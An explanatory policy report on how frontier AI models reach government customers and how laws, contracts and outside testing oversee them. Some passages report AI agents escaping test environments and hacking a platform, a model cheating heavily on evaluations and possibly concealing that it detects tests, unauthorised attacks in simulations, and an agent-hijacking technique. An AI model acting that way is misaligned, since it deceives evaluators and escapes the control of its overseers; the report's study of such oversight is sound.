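# Oversight of Frontier AI Models and of Their Use by Government Customers

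## How frontier AI models reach government users

Frontier models are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Only a few companies train them. Anthropic makes Claude, Google makes Gemini, OpenAI makes the models behind ChatGPT, and xAI makes Grok. These developers sell largely the same models to government customers as to private users and businesses. Government customers are public bodies, above all armed forces, intelligence services, police and border agencies.

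Governments can use the same frontier models as civilian customers because the technology is dual-use, meaning it is useful for both civilian and military or coercive purposes. A model that summarises contracts for a law firm can summarise intercepted messages for an intelligence service without the developer altering it. This makes oversight harder, because an inspector who examines a language model does not know even roughly what the buyer will do with it, as they would with a missile. Critics say the present arrangements lack external oversight, meaning checks by people whom neither the developer nor the government customer appoints or controls. They say that too few outsiders examine the models and that hardly anyone independent examines what government customers do with them.

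### The contracts of July 2025

The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War) greatly expanded its direct business with the developers on 14 July 2025. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards of up to 200 million dollars each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*. Actual payments may be much lower. The Pentagon had already announced OpenAI's award a month earlier, as Dawn reported.

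The Decoder described the deals as two-year prototype agreements, a flexible type of contract outside the standard federal procurement rules. The department spoke of "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps, but did not specify the missions, as Albon noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025).

More detail became public only in September 2026, through a news outlet's Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) drew on more than 400 pages released in the suit, many of them heavily redacted. Under the contracts, the companies build prototypes for uses that range from logistics and military intelligence to "warfighting". The companies may receive test datasets and briefings on military operations, and in return they brief the department on their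 models and forecast the risks of the next generation. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that having companies forecast these risks is a conflict of interest, because it lets them assess the dangers of their own products. She wants independent assessment instead.

### From the developer to the user

OpenAI's models are a convenient example because they have reached the US military by several routes. Training a model produces a very large file of numbers, called the weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model. At this stage, only OpenAI holds the weights and writes the rules. These rules include a usage policy, which sets out what customers may do, and safeguards, which are technical limits such as trained refusals, filters and usage monitoring.

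In the simplest case, the model stays in a cloud that the developer controls. The user's question goes to the developer's computers and the answer comes back, but the weights never leave. Members of the public use ChatGPT this way, and officials use AI models this way in their private capacity. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports one official's claim that a paid Claude account at home does in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems.

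The developer can also place the model in another company's cloud. This suits governments because the large cloud companies already run data centres with the necessary security approvals. Oracle, for example, says it operates ten cloud regions for the US government and its customers, with approvals up to Top Secret (Edwards, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*, 2026). The cloud company runs the machines, while the developer supplies the model and normally its usage policy. Public announcements rarely make clear which company controls the weights, and therefore which one could switch the model off.

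Models can also reach government users through an integrator, a company that builds a developer's model into its own product and supplies that product to the government. Palantir, a data-analysis company, does this with the Maven Smart System, a platform for military intelligence and targeting. The model inside Maven can change, and for a time it was Claude. According to remarks by the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, in Vincent's report, the department had moved all the Maven work to other suppliers by September 2026, and users were comparing ChatGPT with Grok. When a model is supplied this way, the developer's immediate customer may be the integrator. The developer's usage policy then binds government users only to the extent that the integrator's contract with the government includes the policy's terms.

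Maven is one of several such products. The July 2025 announcement also listed an Army workspace powered by the company Ask Sage, the Advana data platform, and the "Edge Data Mesh", a set of data nodes with built-in AI models.

### GenAI.mil, the unclassified portal

Most military users access frontier models through GenAI.mil, a website the Pentagon runs for its own staff. It opened in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors, with Google's Gemini as its first model. ChatGPT and Grok went live on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). A dispute over contract terms ended a plan to add Claude.

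The dates are somewhat uncertain because announcements came well before working systems. In February 2026, MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* described Grok as the second model on the portal and ChatGPT as the next. In July, *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) repeated a report that models from seven companies were running there at classified levels. Vincent's later account, drawn from officials and the department's own press releases, contradicts both.

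All three models on the portal are approved for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's grade for cloud systems that store sensitive but unclassified information. ChatGPT Mil, the military version, is for planning, policy, logistics and administration, while Grok for Government supports work such as market research for procurement staff, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. Grok's maker supplies the portal under the name Starshield AI. Much of this is ordinary office work, but some is closer to operations. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports that the head of the Pentagon's GenAI task force said his team had worked with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division on an AI agent that cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15.

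Use has grown fast, though the published figures measure different things. The department counted one million unique users after two months, 1.3 million after five and 1.7 million by the summer, including people who logged in once and never returned. In September 2026, a senior official cited more than two million users in a single week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026). Either the arrival of ChatGPT and Grok brought in many people at once, or the summer figure was already out of date. In both cases, the portal now reaches well over half of the workforce it serves and produces more traffic than any human reviewer could read in full.

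The department decides who may log in to this network and what information they may enter. The developer's usage policy also applies, but with fewer restrictions. OpenAI lifted many of its usual restrictions for GenAI.mil but kept some safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*, which cites Reuters.

### Classified networks

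The armed forces plan missions and select targets on classified networks, and OpenAI needed a separate agreement to work there. According to The Decoder, in early February 2026 Claude was the only one of the four companies' models available on these networks, through third-party providers. OpenAI reached its own agreement on 27 February. On 1 May, the Pentagon announced that eight companies would deploy their technology on classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (now the parent of xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic is not on the list because it refused the Pentagon's terms.

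The agreements cover two grades of network. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) explains that Impact Level 6 is for data classified as secret, while Impact Level 7, a semi-official term, is for the most highly classified systems. A Pentagon spokesperson told the outlet that some of the companies were already on contract and others were still settling details. The announcement did not include prices or starting dates.

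The eight companies also supply different things. Michael distinguished between developers of proprietary models, infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and suppliers of open-source models. Open-source models are a special case for oversight because a customer can keep a copy of the weights and run the model without the developer.

For proprietary models, the developer's control varies by agreement. OpenAI states in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that its models run only in the cloud, that it operates the safeguards, and that engineers and safety researchers with security clearances take part. It adds that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement. Google appears to have kept less control. According to Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*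 (2026), Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that the company cannot veto uses and has promised to modify its safety filters at the government's request. Neither account is neutral, since OpenAI was defending its own deal and Turner had tried to prevent Google's. Developers have the least control in air-gapped deployments, where the model runs on a network with no connection to them. The customer then holds a working copy, and the developer's rules apply only through the contract and any refusals that remain from the model's training.

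Armed forces are the best-documented government customers, but there are many others. In 2025 the Pentagon's AI office was working with the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government, to open purchasing channels to other agencies, according to TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’*. Federal police and border agencies can buy through such channels. The Pentagon's task force has also worked with FBI and Coast Guard staff to build a reporting tool for security at the football World Cup. Developers also sell to foreign governments.

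### The model and the use

Oversight can apply to a model or to its use, and much of the public argument confuses the two. Evaluators can test whether a model is dangerous, for example whether it helps a novice make a biological weapon, can break into computer networks, or evades its operators' control. They can run these tests before release, and the findings for a given version of the model hold for every customer. Nobody can determine before delivery whether a particular customer will misuse the model, because that depends on who the user is, which data the user adds and what legal authority covers the task.

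A model can pass every safety test and still be used for a harmful purpose. Legal experts told Nolan that US authorities may lawfully buy personal data from commercial brokers and feed it to an AI system, which in practice could amount to mass surveillance of Americans. This requires the model to sort and combine records, an ability that insurance companies also pay for and that no laboratory test would classify as dangerous.

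The customer's own data can also affect what a model reveals. MeriTalk reported a hypothetical example from Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom. A military organisation connects a model to its maintenance schedules, supply records, readiness data and deployment plans, each of them properly protected. Someone asks which units will struggle in the next 60 days. The answer is a list of the force's weak points, which no single document contained. A tester who saw only the model could not have foreseen that list or judged who should read it.

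Oversight of the models and oversight of their use overlap at some points. A Google DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan anonymously objected that the company offers general-purpose models which nobody has specifically trained or evaluated for surveillance or weapons. Evaluators can't judge whether a model is reliable enough without knowing what it will be used for. If a developer loosens the filters for a government customer, tests of the public version no longer apply to the version that customer has, so an outside evaluator would need to know which version each customer received.

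### Five questions for any mechanism

Many mechanisms could do some of this checking, including laws on developers, outside tests, contract terms, technical controls, company boards, military lawyers, legislative committees, courts and independent reviewers with security clearances. They differ so much that comparing them requires a common set of questions.

- What can the people who do the checking see? They may have the model itself, a log of prompts, a summary that the customer wrote, or nothing beyond press reports.
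- What standard do they apply? "Lawful" is one standard and "within the developer's usage policy" is another, and a use can meet the first and fail the second.
- Who appoints them, and who can dismiss them? An engineer on the developer's payroll may know a great deal and still not be independent.
- What can they stop? Some can block a single request or end a contract. Others can only write a report after the event.
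- Who learns the result? A finding that stays inside a classified file may correct one unit's conduct, but it gives the public and the courts nothing to act on.

An accountability gap exists when a harmful use could occur and no independent party would learn of it, judge it, stop it or make anyone answer for it. In terms of the five questions, every available mechanism fails on at least one important point. For example, the only people who can see the use may not be independent.

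The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's model in the 2026 bombardment of Iran, including for "target identification". An American airstrike on the first day of the war killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. When Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether his company's tools had played a part in that strike, he said he did not know. His answer shows that Anthropic could not see whether its model was used in the strike, or at least that its chief executive had not found out. It does not yet establish an accountability gap, because military investigators, an inspector general or a congressional committee may have had access to records that Anthropic lacked. There would be a full accountability gap only if those bodies also lacked either the information, the independence or the power to act on it.

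## What the laws on frontier developers require and leave out

Developers seldom volunteer everything an outsider would need to judge their models. A law can compel them to hand over documents, report accidents by a deadline or admit an inspector. The European Union, California and New York have each passed such a law since 2024. Researchers complain that such rules rely too much on developers to judge themselves and hardly cover how armed forces and police use the models.

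### The risks that policymakers watch

Before most of these laws were passed, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argued in *Mind the Gap* that policymakers had focused on one danger, that an AI model might help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, while armed forces were already using AI for intelligence, surveillance and the selection of targets. They cited three Israeli systems, Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which in their account contributed to a large civilian death toll in Gaza by drawing on faulty personal data. None of these is a general-purpose model, as they acknowledged. Their evidence on general-purpose models consisted largely of sales pitches, such as a proposal to use images from OpenAI's DALL-E to help Pentagon computers make sense of a battlefield. The report two years later that US Central Command had used Anthropic's model to identify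 targets in Iran makes their concern much harder to dismiss.

Khlaaf and her co-authors also showed how a rule can miss military use without explicitly exempting it. A 2023 US executive order made developers report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Hardly any model had used that much computing by 2024, so an army could use an existing one without triggering a report. They wanted policymakers to look at training data instead, because personal information that companies collect for advertising can also help a military system find people. They suggested removing such data from commercial models and considering separate models for military use. These changes would end the practice of selling largely the same model to everyone. Neither the EU nor the two states require them.

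They called the weapons risk hypothetical, but that judgement looks weaker now for dangerous capabilities in general. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Regulators had good reason to worry about what models can do, but they could have worried about targeting as well.

Researchers sometimes leave out military use deliberately. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses how well 24 countries have prepared for the risks of frontier AI. It describes military applications as an important part of the subject but excludes them as outside its research focus. A country can therefore do well on the report's 22 indicators even if its military uses frontier models without any outside check.

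### Models used inside the company

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) addresses the complaint that developers largely check themselves. It compares the three laws and a federal bill, as they stood in January 2026, on how well each covers models that developers use only internally. Such models can be riskier than the public versions because staff often work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and a company may let an internal model change its code or start training runs.

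Kwon and Casper found three gaps in the laws, the first of which is unclear scope. Developers in California and New York must review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither statute defines the word. It could refer to hours of use, the number of connected systems or how much the company relies on the results.

Disclosure can also lag behind changes to a model. A developer might assess a model in January, then fine-tune it daily and connect it to new tools throughout February. By March, the model's abilities may be quite different. If the developer considers each change minor, it does not have to disclose any of them until its next quarterly summary to the state, and that summary does not include the underlying test results.

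The information gap is probably the hardest to close. A regulator can demand documents only about models it knows to exist. Customers, researchers and rivals notice the faults of a model that a company sells, but they can't do this for one it keeps in-house. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where US government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it comes in.

They covered the developer's own use of its models, not use by government customers. Still, a model on a classified network resembles one used inside a company. Both may have looser safeguards, both handle sensitive data, and few outsiders can notice when either fails. The legal position differs, though, because both states define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. On a plain reading, a developer that supplies a new model to the Pentagon has deployed it and must publish a transparency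 report, even if nobody else can buy that model.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Each must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, review it every year, and publish a transparency report before releasing a new frontier model. It must also send the state confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

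New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its provisions are nearly identical to those of California's law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an ordinary critical incident. As Kwon and Casper explain, developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services and renew it every two years. New York will therefore have a list of the companies it regulates, while California has to work out which companies its law covers. Unlike New York's act, California's law protects whistleblowers among the employees who manage critical risks and requires an anonymous channel for their concerns.

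Neither California nor New York has an inspector who can check a developer's account against the model. Officials receive the company's description of its risks and may pass it on to other parts of government. The penalties are also modest. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company subject to the law's main duties. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

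SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk supports much of what Khlaaf and colleagues said about earlier policy. A risk qualifies only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage. The model must also give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evade control. An intelligence analyst who uses a model to find targets is supervising it, so this work would rarely fit the definition. A search through the purchased location data of thousands of Americans would not fit either, because it injures nobody in the statute's sense.

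SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. A developer that learned of a dangerous but lawful Pentagon use would have no duty under the statute to treat it as a catastrophic risk. The exclusion applies only if the use is lawful, but the statute does not designate anyone to decide whether it is.

Federal law could still affect both states' laws. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), a reworked House bill would displace only state AI laws that are less strict than its own rules.

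### The European Union

The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The act's official text, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), requires every such developer to keep technical documentation and give part of it to companies that build the model into their own products. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must also evaluate these models, reduce the risks they find, secure the models and report serious incidents.

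OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which turns these duties into detailed steps. Signatories must always examine four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Surveillance and targeting are not among the four, so the complaint of Khlaaf and colleagues applies to the code as well. The code is stronger than the state laws in one respect, because developers must give the regulator detailed reports on models they place on the market. Kwon and Casper note that for a model that never leaves the company, the regulator mainly receives a high-level description of the company's procedures.

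Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties, with far broader powers than either American state has. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), it may request documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order corrective measures and fine a developer up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the market and, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, commission independent evaluations that include access to source code.

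| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In application | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Strictest duties fall on | Developers of models with systemic risk | Frontier developers with revenue above 500 million dollars | Frontier developers with revenue above 500 million dollars |
| Serious incidents | Report without undue delay | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
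| Official access to the model | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher | 1 million dollars per violation | 1 million dollars, then 3 million for later violations |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It postponed the rules on "high-risk" AI systems, which include many police and border uses, to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products were postponed to 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The amendment did not change when enforcement against developers of general-purpose models starts.

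The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the office had asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored the models after release, both of which the act requires.

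The first real test of enforcement came from the agents that broke out of test environments during the summer. In early November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her as saying that the companies do not always know what their agents are doing. If so, a duty to report will miss incidents that the companies have not noticed.

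It is also unclear whether the act covers these incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A Commission official told Punto Informatico, in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The companies may well challenge this broad interpretation in court. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people as saying that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps that month. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

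Even with these powers, the Commission depends heavily on what developers tell it. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups argued that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, so the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell also signed the letter.

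### The EU's military exclusion

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems in so far as they are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a private contractor carries out the activity.

The word "exclusively" prevents a developer from avoiding the EU AI Act simply by adding an army to its customers. Under *Recital 24*, a passage of the preamble that guides interpretation, a system sold for both military and civilian purposes falls within the act, and its provider should make it comply. The army's use of that system remains outside the act.

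Paragraph 3 excludes AI "systems", meaning finished products, and does not mention the general-purpose models inside them. Paragraphs 6 and 8, on research, mention both systems and models. This difference suggests that a developer still has duties for its model when a customer builds a purely military product on it. A government could object that paragraph 3 also protects its competence over national security in general terms. The argument from the wording seems the better one for a model on sale to civilians, and weaker for one that a developer builds only for an army.

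A developer that sells one general-purpose model to both hospitals and the army of an EU country must document the model, evaluate it if it carries systemic risk, and answer the Commission's questions. The sale to the army does not change these duties. The AI Act also covers a hospital that uses an assistant built on the model to sort patients by urgency, and stricter duties may apply once the high-risk rules take effect.

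The army then uses the same assistant to sort intelligence reports and propose targets, a use the act does not cover. If the assistant gives a patient the wrong priority and the patient dies, the developer may have to report a serious incident. Because military use is excluded, lawyers could argue over whether the developer owes any report about the underlying model when the assistant proposes the wrong building and civilians die, and the developer may never hear of the strike.

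If the developer builds a version with looser filters for the army alone, the act does not cover that version as a finished system. The Commission can still examine the model sold to hospitals, but its findings may not hold for the army's version. If the army later lends its system to the police or a disaster relief agency, the act applies, and under recital 24 the new user should make sure that the system complies.

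*The AI Act National Security Exception*, an analysis on the constitutional law forum Verfassungsblog, argues that the act's exclusion of national security contravenes earlier EU case law and that the line between national and public security is hard to draw in practice. A police unit that uses a model to look for terrorists could plausibly claim to be doing either, but the act would apply only if the work counted as public security.

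The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in 2024 with different exclusions from the EU's. Article 3 excludes all matters of national defence, without a qualifier such as "exclusively". States also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, provided they respect international human rights law and their own democratic institutions. The EU's exclusion has no such condition. But the convention binds states, and it gives no regulator the power to fine a developer or examine a model.

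The EU exclusion hardly matters for the Pentagon's use of ChatGPT or Grok on American networks, because that use takes place outside the EU. But the developers also sell models in Europe, so the Commission can question them about models that closely resemble the ones American soldiers use.

### Would heavier regulation help?

The present laws still apply to the developer behind a military product, so they can help correct faults in the model itself. If a regulator finds that a model's agents escape control, or that an attacker can easily strip out its safeguards, the developer has to fix the model, and every customer that receives the new version benefits, an army as much as a hospital. The laws do not cover harm that depends on the customer's data, orders or settings, which a regulator of developers would not see.

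The legislators also justified the exclusion in recital 24. They described public international law as the more appropriate framework for military AI, including the use of lethal force, and noted that national security remains the sole responsibility of member states. A product regulator in Brussels is not well placed to judge whether a strike was proportionate. That is a good reason to assign the question to another body, but only if that body actually checks.

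Kwon and Casper favour closing the gaps they found, but they describe several drawbacks of placing heavier duties on developers. Broad rules on internal use could burden ordinary research, because a model may be doing useful work while it is still being developed. Regulators who collect detailed test results also collect trade secrets, which could leak to competitors. Companies may train their models to pass whatever evaluation triggers a duty. Agencies would also need secure facilities and expert staff to interpret what they received.

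Even deciding which models a stricter law should cover is difficult. Kwon and Casper suggest rules based on what a model does, for example whether the company relies on it for important work, but regulators can't easily verify what the company reports. A threshold based on computing power is easier to check but tracks risk less closely. Khlaaf and colleagues criticize computing thresholds on similar grounds, citing evidence that developers can match a large model's abilities with much less computing power.

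Formal EU proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could also raise tensions with the United States, according to Bloomberg. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

Kwon and Casper reply that banks, nuclear plants and drug companies already let regulators verify confidential information, and that developers could apply to internal models the precautions they already take for public ones. This is convincing for developers' own use of their models, but stricter versions of the same laws would do much less to oversee government use. Even if California required more reporting and raised its fines, the state would still not learn what an intelligence agency typed into a model.

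### What regulators can learn about customers

The laws do require developers to disclose some general information about use. A transparency report under SB 53 must state a model's intended uses and any generally applicable restrictions on them. The report need not mention an exception granted to a single customer, because that exception is not generally applicable. OpenAI therefore probably would not have to report that it lifted many of its usual restrictions for the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal. A reader of the public report could wrongly conclude that the ordinary usage policy covers every customer.

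The EU's documentation rules are similar. Developers must describe a model's intended tasks and its usage policy, and give much the same information to integrators. They need not list their customers or record what each one does with the model. The duty to monitor models after release might reveal more, but developers receive no data from air-gapped systems.

California's SB 53 similarly limits whistleblower protection to certain employees of the developer, including an engineer who learns from a customer's complaint that a model is failing dangerously. It does not protect the soldier or intelligence analyst who saw the model fail, because they work for the government.

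From 2 December 2027, the EU will require public bodies to assess how certain high-risk AI systems could affect people's fundamental rights before using them, update the assessment when circumstances change and send the results to a supervisory authority. Uuk reports that the Commission has published a draft template for the assessment and will take comments until 15 January 2027. For police and border uses, the supervisor must be a data protection authority or a body with comparable independence. This comes close to external oversight of use, since the supervisor does not answer to the police force whose assessment it receives. An army that uses the same model only for defence will not have to do the assessment.

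## Outside testing and incident disclosure

The disclosure laws mostly provide evidence written by the developer, but an outside test can provide evidence from another organisation, whose staff run the model on a set of tasks and report what they find. In the United States and Britain, this testing is nearly always voluntary, so the developer has a say in what the testers see and often in what they publish.

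### How an outside test works

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether AI agents could act dangerously without human direction. Its June 2026 pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is fairly typical. The process begins when the developer offers access. OpenAI gave METR online access to the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards (METR, 2026). METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the working text a model writes before it answers. OpenAI also provided a guide to setting the model up as an agent, along with updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.

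METR then gave the model software tasks to estimate how long a job it could finish on its own. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. The model cheated so much that METR could not measure it properly, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Apollo Research, another group with early access, found that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote far less often than its predecessor that it was being tested. The model may detect tests less often, or it may still detect them but no longer write this down. If it still detects them, its good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

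METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary. METR discloses this at the top of the page, but readers can't tell whether OpenAI asked for changes.

According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for these evaluations, though developers provide access and free use of their models. METR reported about 71 million dollars in new funding commitments over six months in 2026, so it doesn't need developers' money. But it does need a developer's cooperation to test a model whose weights are private, and the developer can decline the next test. METR was able to test the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen without any company involvement because anyone can download their weights.

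METR has published criticism despite this dependence. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk of catastrophe from automating AI research. Anthropic planned to revise the report. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* took the expected changes into account and still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected that a survey of how people used the model had too small a sample and revealed little about the overall risk.

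METR has also examined models that the public cannot buy. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models between 16 February and 16 March 2026. This access partly closes the information gap that Kwon and Casper found in the laws, but only while the four companies agree to take part.

The developer decides whether a bad test result delays a release, and evaluators cannot order a delay or any other response. Companies may add safeguards, disclose the problem or postpone the launch, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

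### The two government institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute* reported that the agreements would give the institute access to new models before and after release.

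CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, and it has renegotiated its older agreements to fit the current administration's policy. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports a total of more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, but does not name the models. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced or no safeguards so that testers can see what the models can do when unrestricted. Staff from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

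The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's technology department, works in much the same way. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) calls the company's agreements with both institutes voluntary. No law requires a developer to submit a model to either institute or to wait for its results.

Voluntary testing can still find serious faults. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on websites for its user. CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but its staff then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time. CAISI had early access to the product but tested its security after release, when customers were already using it.

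In 2026, a British institute tested how well GPT-5.5 could attack computer systems. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute used 95 narrow tasks in four grades of difficulty. On the expert tasks, GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4 per cent, compared with 68.6 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 52.4 per cent for the older GPT-5.4. The institute also ran a 32-step simulation of an intrusion into a company's network, and GPT-5.5 completed all the steps in 2 of 10 attempts. This shows that the model can complete the simulation, but ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 56 per cent.

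Outside test results can also reach customers late. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and described it in its *Safety overview* (2026) as its first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cyber capability. On 28 September the UK AI Security Institute published its finding that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. OpenAI may have known of the result before the launch, but its customers had to wait until more than three weeks after it.

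### The NSA's new role

President Trump brought an intelligence agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), into outside testing in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. The order gave officials until 1 August to set up a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary early-access system, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models are asked to give agencies and selected private partners access for 30 days before release, as Breaking Defense (2026) explains. They can refuse, but they can't opt out of the NSA's benchmarking.

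The order disclaims any power to license or clear models in advance, but Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warns that the order's procedures could become requirements in practice. Something similar may have happened within weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.6*, a commentary on that model's safety documents, says that only users the White House had specifically approved could use the model at first. If so, the government can slow a release through informal pressure, without publishing a standard or a reason.

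The NSA is a poor choice for external oversight of government use because it is part of the Pentagon and is the sort of agency that would buy these models. The benchmark is also secret, whereas the EU publishes its criteria for models with systemic risk, as Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) points out. CAISI's parent institute, which does not fight wars or gather intelligence, has only a consulting role in setting up the new system, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. It makes sense to involve the NSA, which knows more about cyberattacks than almost anyone. But its expertise helps in assessing what a model can do to American networks, and much less in assessing whether an American agency is misusing the model.

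### The promises of September 2026

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September. On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

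Under the Accord, each company should monitor its models through internal controls and have an internal team check that the controls work. An independent external auditor should also assess them, and an independent committee of the board should receive the reports. Nobody can enforce these steps in court. Illinois requires safety audits by law, but the Accord suggests only that its steps may become law "over time", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

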